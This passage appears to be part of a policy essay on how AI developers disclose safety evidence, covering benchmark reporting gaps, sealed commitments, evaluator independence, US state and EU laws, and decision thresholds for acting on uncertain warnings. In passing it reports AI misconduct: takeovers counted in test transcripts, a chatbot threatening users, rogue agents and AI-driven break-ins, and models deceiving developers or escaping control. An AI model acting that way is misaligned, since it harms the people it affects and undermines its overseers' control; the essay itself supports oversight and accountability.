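The tool also traces each score to the exact test that produced it. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to a 500-question version of that benchmark.

The designers applied the tool to 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the token limit or the prompt format. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the scheme calls for. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers filled in 0.0%.

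These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with danger. A blank field may also mean that nobody copied the information from a system card into the databases. But two other findings suggest that the gaps matter, because readers usually can't compare a published score with a second one, which might well be different. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the scheme's 5% threshold in about half of cases (51.9%).

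### When secrecy is justified

Developers have good reasons to withhold parts of this evidence. A biology test may contain instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. A report on software flaws can help criminals until the software's maker fixes the flaws. Customers' conversations and records of trial participants and hacking victims contain private information. A description of how a developer got the best performance from its model may reveal techniques that competitors would copy.

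These reasons mostly apply to test questions, transcripts and elicitation methods, and hardly ever to the number of attempts, the range of uncertainty or the baseline. McCaslin and colleagues show how little a developer may need to hide even in a biology question. In their example, they black out the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps, but still show the form of the question, the length of the answer and the question's difficulty (54th percentile), so readers can judge roughly what the test required.

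A developer that withholds something should say so and explain why. California already has a similar rule, described below, for the safety documents it requires.

### Four ways to publish less than everything

**Aggregate figures** show how often something happened without revealing the details, but they can mislead if the categories are too broad. Suppose reviewers find that 94% of the software flaws a model reports are real. If 90% of the reports concern memory errors and 99% of those are real, then only about half of the remaining reports, which concern logic flaws, are real. A developer should therefore break down its totals wherever the model's reliability is likely to vary.

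**Delayed release** works well for software flaws, which stop being dangerous once most users have installed the fix. Anthropic's Glasswing ledger uses this approach. The developer should set the publication date in advance, so it can't keep extending the delay because the results are embarrassing. Delay is much less useful for biology, since a recipe for a pathogen will be just as dangerous in two years.

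**Confidential access** lets an outsider examine evidence that the developer doesn't publish. Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for withholding sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the system card. The statement should cover what the body saw, what it could not see and whether it agrees with the conclusion. "We read all 40 transcripts and counted 12 takeovers, but we were not allowed to repeat the test" would be far more useful than "we reviewed the evaluation".

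**Sealed commitments** use cryptographic hashes like those Anthropic published for some of Mythos Preview's findings. A developer could also publish the hash of a test plan before testing, and later use the hash to prove that it did not change the threshold after seeing the results.

If the sealed document contains only a number of successes out of 200, there are just 201 possibilities, and anyone can hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random string to the document prevents this. A dishonest developer could also seal several documents with different results and later open only the flattering one. To rule that out, it should list all its sealed documents in one place, with the date it will open each one. Even then, a seal proves only that the document is unchanged, not that the results in it are true.

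### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is independent if it can report bad news without suffering for it. Payment is the most obvious threat to this, as with Irregular, whose customers include the developers whose models it tests. But an unpaid evaluator may also fear losing access to the next model. Readers should therefore know:

- who chose the evaluator, who pays it, and whether it owns shares in the developer or sells it other services
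- whether it could choose its own tests
- what it was allowed to see
- whether the developer could delay, edit or block its report

OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 research partners would have done badly on the last point, because it required the company's written approval before publication.

An evaluator's access determines which problems it can find. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of information: how a company says it governs itself, its internal procedures, how staff follow them in practice, and technical information about its models and systems. For example, a reviewer who read only Anthropic's policies would have learned that the company used biological filters, but would have needed access to the systems themselves to find out that the filters were off for some of the traffic.

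In the least demanding review they describe, reviewers use only the first kind of information, and the company announces that a review took place without giving its result. Such an announcement could make a company look careful without giving the public any evidence. In their most thorough version, reviewers use all four kinds of information, the public gets a summary report, and selected outsiders get the details.

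An independent reviewer may still lack the skills to do the job well. A large accounting firm may know how to check whether companies follow their own rules but know little about AI. A small evaluation firm may have the opposite problem, so Homewood and colleagues suggest that the two could work together. They also distinguish compliance from adequacy, since a reviewer can confirm that a company followed its safety framework exactly even if the framework is too weak to prevent harm.

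Opening a company's systems to outsiders is also risky. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to access banking data from Capital One. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and having them read the most sensitive ones in a secure room. Banks routinely take these precautions, and the risk is a better reason to adopt them than to refuse reviews.

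### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

California was the first American state to require safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). After amendments in March, New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The table compares the two laws with the EU's AI Act and the code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with it. The texts of the state laws are from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

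| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Developers of general-purpose models; stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Published | Safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same, but the framework must be detailed | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to address the risk |
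| Sent to authorities | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | Same, plus a statement of ownership | Under the code, the framework and a full report on each model |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
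| False statements | Banned if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Same | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ greatly. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission could now fine developers 3% of a year's revenue, inspect models and restrict their sale. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate the fine would be about $1.4 billion.

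Both state laws allow developers to redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. A developer that redacts anything must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These requirements make it harder to hide a gap, and investigators can ask for the full version later.

The ban on false statements is the most relevant rule because it covers exaggeration as well as reassurance. But it is narrow. The laws define "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. An inflated count of software flaws would probably fall outside the ban. The laws also exempt reasonable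 statements made in good faith, which would protect most forecasts. If a chief executive says only that they worry about a disaster, without giving a probability, the statement contains little that a court could find false.

Another weakness is that the state laws require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but let the developers decide much of what those frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 developers between 8% and 34% on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a developer could probably continue development without violating its framework.

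### Incidents that the laws miss

The state laws' definition of a reportable incident is just as narrow. A developer must report a death or injury caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the California law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this omission a mistake. New York's definition is the same, so its shorter reporting deadline would not have helped.

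The EU's code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could fall under the five-day limit if the Act applies to models still in testing, which is disputed.

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. A company that doesn't look for incidents can therefore go months without reporting one and still comply with the law. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January break-in. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, including break-ins at other organizations. This rule would suit OpenAI, which says it has already strengthened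 its monitoring, but it would also close this gap.

The public would still learn little from the reports, because both states exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027 in California and in 2028 in New York. Investigators can find out more, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities.

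### Audits in Illinois and the threat of a federal override

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A ban on false statements takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts of interest. It also says that developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, but not necessarily whether its public warnings are accurate.

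As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considers onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but courts could strike one down in those lawsuits, or Congress could override it with a new statute.

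The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July. It would make developers of the most advanced models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The original version would also have replaced the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, announced on 19 November that stricter state laws would survive, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not accepted the changes by 1 December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a federal law that weakens the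 state rules less likely.

The heads of several leading companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, have also signed an accord with Trump on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, so it adds no legal duty to publish anything.

### What no law requires

California and New York require a summary of a developer's risk assessments and their results, and a system card can serve as that summary. They leave the developer to decide how much detail to include. Neither law, nor the EU's, specifically requires a developer to tell the public:

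- how many attempts it made, and how many failed
- how much effort it put into elicitation
- what baseline it used, and how uncertain the result is
- which other tests the model failed
- how likely it considers a predicted harm, and by when
- what evidence would lower that estimate
- how often outside testers got past its safeguards, and after how many hours

Under the EU's code, regulators may see much of this in the full model reports, but the public gets a summary at most. The state laws require a developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, which may mean disclosing that none were.

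The public reports are also tied to releases. Giving a model to selected customers counts as a release under the state laws, so a limited launch like Mythos Preview's would probably require a report. A company doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only internally, although the state receives a confidential summary of the risks. Claims that AI is speeding up its own development are based largely on such internal use. The revised FRONTIER Act would reportedly add disclosure and audit rules for this kind of work.

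Changes to the state laws could come sooner. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions that determine which developers SB 53 covers, but the department doesn't have to reconsider what those developers must publish. New York's new AI office can make rules itself, and its yearly reports from 2028 must include any changes to the law that it recommends.

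## Whether to act before the evidence is complete

Even if lawmakers close those gaps, governments will have to respond to some warnings before anyone can confirm or refute them. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worse when the company under scrutiny holds the data, because the company can delay action by withholding it.

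### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, arguing that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. That month 17 researchers made a similar argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risk, because a major law that misunderstands the risk could do more harm than good. They also called for more research and transparency, an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring of real misuse, and a blueprint that states in advance which policy should follow from which finding.

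The publication Transformer noted that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that a government that waits for evidence will get a biased selection of it. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study the harms that are easiest to measure, and many of them have worked for technology companies or taken their money. A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

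Casper and colleagues compare the calls for more evidence with those that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print his words next to a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. They also point out that five of the 17 researchers, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to technology companies that their statement did not disclose.

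The undisclosed ties don't refute the statement, and people who want to stall ask for evidence in much the same words as careful people do. The comparison with tobacco has limits. Cigarette makers denied the danger of their product, while some leading figures in AI draw attention to its risks, as AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* acknowledges. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also draws lessons from tobacco and oil, but cautions that AI companies may have different motives. Still, a developer can delay action without denying anything, by warning in general terms and withholding the results that a regulator would need. It can also send regulators more complex material than they can process, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) calls information capture.

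Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence. The paper lists 15 process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By its count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

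Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a rule requiring it, partly because lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, where an opponent in court could find them. A rule that only made developers publish what they already knew would give them even more reason to avoid learning about dangers, so it also has to require them to look for dangers.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since both want more transparency and the high standard of evidence applies only to highly committal policy. They disagree more about timing. Bommasani and colleagues wanted further studies before deciding which models a transparency law should cover, because no solid evidence supported the existing thresholds based on computing power. Casper and colleagues reply that a badly placed threshold in a registration rule would only cause a few companies some unnecessary paperwork.

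Bommasani and many of the same researchers published a second paper in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* describes the paper's aim as speeding up the search for evidence, so that governments are not paralysed without it. California then passed SB 53, largely a disclosure law. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what AI researchers around the world agree on, also recommended that governments set up reporting by developers to generate evidence. By then, few people in the debate still argued that governments should wait for proof before asking for information.

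### Believing a warning and acting on it

A government can have good reason to act on a warning it thinks is probably wrong, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent half of a possible $1 billion loss. If the loss has probability p, the precaution saves $500 million × p on average, which is more than it costs when p exceeds 2%. At 3%, the government should pay for the precaution even though there is a 97% chance that the loss won't happen.

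In general, the threshold equals the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If the precaution cost $200 million, the threshold would be 40%. If it still cost $10 million but prevented only a twentieth of the loss, the threshold would be 20%. Evidence that a precaution works can therefore matter as much as evidence that the danger is real, because a measure that does nothing about a danger isn't worth paying for, even for someone who is 90% sure the danger is real.

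Some scholars argue that extinction would be so great a loss that even a tiny probability of it justifies almost any precaution. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept this reasoning but doubt that it does much to settle whether to restrict AI. Powerful AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states kept developing it. Since enormous losses could follow from either restricting AI or not restricting it, the decision depends on how much a particular measure would change the risk, which usually nobody has estimated.

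### What a false alarm costs

The downside of a precaution includes everything people give up if the danger turns out not to be real. Winter and Bullock, for example, think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. Bad rules are also hard to remove. Suppose the $10 million precaution were permanent and also meant giving up $90 million in benefits if there was no danger. It would then be worth taking only if 500p is greater than 10 + 90(1 − p), which means p must be above about 17%.

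Acting on a false alarm can also concentrate power. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that because other developers can match the leading models within months, governments could keep dangerous abilities out of circulation only by deciding which models anyone may publish. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Controls on AI can also come quickly. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced Anthropic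 to disable both models.

The loss of trust is harder to estimate. If a government acts on 50 separate warnings that each have a 2% chance of being right, about 49 will turn out to be wrong. Each decision may have been sensible, but the public will remember the 49, as critics still remember GPT-2. If people then follow the next precaution only half as well, so that it prevents a quarter of the loss, the probability needed to justify acting doubles to 4%. Developers can limit this damage by publishing their probability estimates, because readers who were told 2% have less reason to feel misled when nothing happens.

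### When waiting is worth it

Economists base part of the case for precaution on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open while information improves (Gollier and Treich, 2003, *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*). Option value can favour delaying a risky release, but also delaying an expensive precaution.

At a probability of 3%, taking the $10 million precaution now brings an expected net gain of $15 million − $10 million, or $5 million. If a $1 million test would settle within a year whether the danger is real, and the precaution would still work just as well then, the government could wait and pay for the precaution only if the danger proved real. Its expected gain would be 0.03 × ($500 million − $10 million) − $1 million, or $13.7 million, so waiting would be much better. But if 70% of the protection disappeared during that year, the expected gain from waiting would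 fall to $3.2 million, and the government should act at once.

Whether waiting brings better evidence depends on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns over time, no matter how little it uses the technology, and that it may be unable to withdraw the technology after a disaster. It is then best to adopt the technology slowly and speed up once a disaster seems unlikely. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only when the technology is used, so regulators learn nothing by waiting.

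In Gans's model, much depends on whether adoption is reversible. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would pay below a 25% probability of harm. If the first period reveals any harm and regulators can then withdraw the technology, adoption pays up to about 39%. At that probability, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.55, and the second an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.61, which is also 0.55. If nobody can withdraw the technology, immediate full adoption is best only below 15%. (These figures follow from Gans's payoff equations. The formula printed for the reversible case in the January 2024 draft has a sign error and would give 61%.)

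Both assumptions fit some of the dangers developers warn about. Laboratory trials and tests on simulated networks can reveal a model's abilities before its release, but how criminals will use it becomes clear only once they have it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. So there is a reasonable case for releasing a worrying model first in a form that its developer can switch off.

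Waiting can also have irreversible effects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how computer scientists were calling for better security in 1976, while the government was still developing the internet. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread out of control and infected 5 to 10% of all connected machines in a day. The security flaws remained when the internet became a commercial network, and by then the insecure design was too widespread to replace.

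In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind rejects waiting for conclusive evidence of severe harms, but would defer work on some risks until models are closer to the relevant abilities, since progress doesn't usually come in large jumps. Deferring is reasonable for measures that developers can adopt quickly but riskier for those that take years, especially now that Mythos Preview's hacking ability has come in about seven months ahead of the trend. For this reason, Winter and Bullock want governments to hire experts and arrange secure testing now, while holding off on heavy regulation.

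### Matching the response to the evidence

The next table applies the threshold to five responses to the same possible $1 billion loss. The costs and effects are invented, and the last column lists evidence that might justify each response.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Pays above | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | $0.2 million | 2% | 1% | A plausible threat model |
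| Fund outside tests | $1 million | 5% | 2% | Early signs of the ability |
| Prepare defences | $20 million | 40% | 5% | The ability, shown in a realistic test |
| Restrict a release | $100 million | 40% | 25% | Measured help to likely attackers, and weak safeguards |
| Halt development | $600 million | 90% | 67% | Strong evidence for every step to the harm, and for the failure of milder measures |

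The first two thresholds are probably too high, because disclosure and tests also improve every later decision. The other thresholds apply only if no other measure is in place. If defences already prevent 40% of the loss, $600 million remains at risk, and a restriction that prevents 40% of that saves $240 million, so its threshold rises from 25% to 42%.

Kapoor and Narayanan stress that defences are also useful whether or not AI makes attacks easier. Hospitals need better computer security anyway, and laboratories need to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If $15 million of the $20 million would be worth spending regardless, the AI warning has to justify only the other $5 million, and the threshold falls to 1.25%. They admit that governments have so far done little to strengthen these defences, and that restricting access might help in the short run. A restriction gives defenders time, but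 they have to use it, and by November maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

They would require more evidence for a stronger measure if it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, restricts people who did not cause those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order banning a downloadable model does all three.

Advocates of a halt answer that the possible loss is far greater than $1 billion. A loss of $100 billion would lower the threshold for halting development to 0.67%, if the other numbers stayed the same. Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), arguing that merely slowing down would leave the threat of extinction in place. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026)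 argues for licensing because the law's usual remedy, compensating victims afterwards, is impossible after a catastrophe.

That is a strong argument for acting before the harm, but it doesn't show which action would work. A worldwide ban would cost far more than $600 million, and the 90% in the table is based on the assumption that nearly everyone obeys. Miotti proposes agreements between countries and measures to deter those that refuse. The case for a ban depends at least as much on whether it would hold as on the probability of extinction, and the warnings from inside AI companies provide no evidence about whether it would hold.

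### Who has to prove what

In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Yampolskiy (2023) argued that companies should have to show that their AI is safe, rather than the public having to show that it isn't. OpenAI has since accepted part of this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, it proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each in a series of capability thresholds. It wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, although this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether its rivals applied similar standards.

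The strictest version of this burden is impossible to meet. Even showing that a safeguard rarely fails takes many tests. If it withstands 149 independent attacks, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 2%, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks, and the result covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. A workable rule would therefore require the risk to be below a stated level. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) describes something similar in Anthropic's draft of a federal law, which would let regulators block a model that might do harm on the scale that the California and New York laws call catastrophic. A regulator needs a limit on both the size of the harm and its probability, but the draft, as Zeteo describes it, doesn't specify the probability.

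Aviation and nuclear companies meet such a burden with a safety case, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given context. The paper also cites a warning that pausing development is so expensive that AI developers will be tempted to comply only superficially. Someone other than the developer must therefore be able to check the case. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of OpenAI's rogue agents struggled to get the full data and could not question the model.

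When a developer won't share its evidence, regulators should by default assume whatever weakens its request. Treating every silence as a sign of danger would reward a company that wants to raise alarm, for example because it hopes for rules that would hurt its competitors. Suppose outsiders can say only that a danger has a probability between 1 and 10%, and that a restriction would do more good than harm if the probability is above 5%. If the developer wants to release its model, regulators should assume 10% until it shows them otherwise. If it wants them to ban a rival's downloadable model, they should assume 1%. In both cases the developer has to produce evidence to get what it wants, and it can show sensitive parts to an independent evaluator in confidence.

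Ordering a test should require much less evidence. A plausible warning is enough, because the test supplies the missing evidence and does little harm if the warning is wrong. Dario Amodei, quoted in Lawfare, has written that the search for evidence must be honest enough to "also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Regulators can hold developers to that standard by stating, before the test begins, which result would lift a restriction and which would tighten it.
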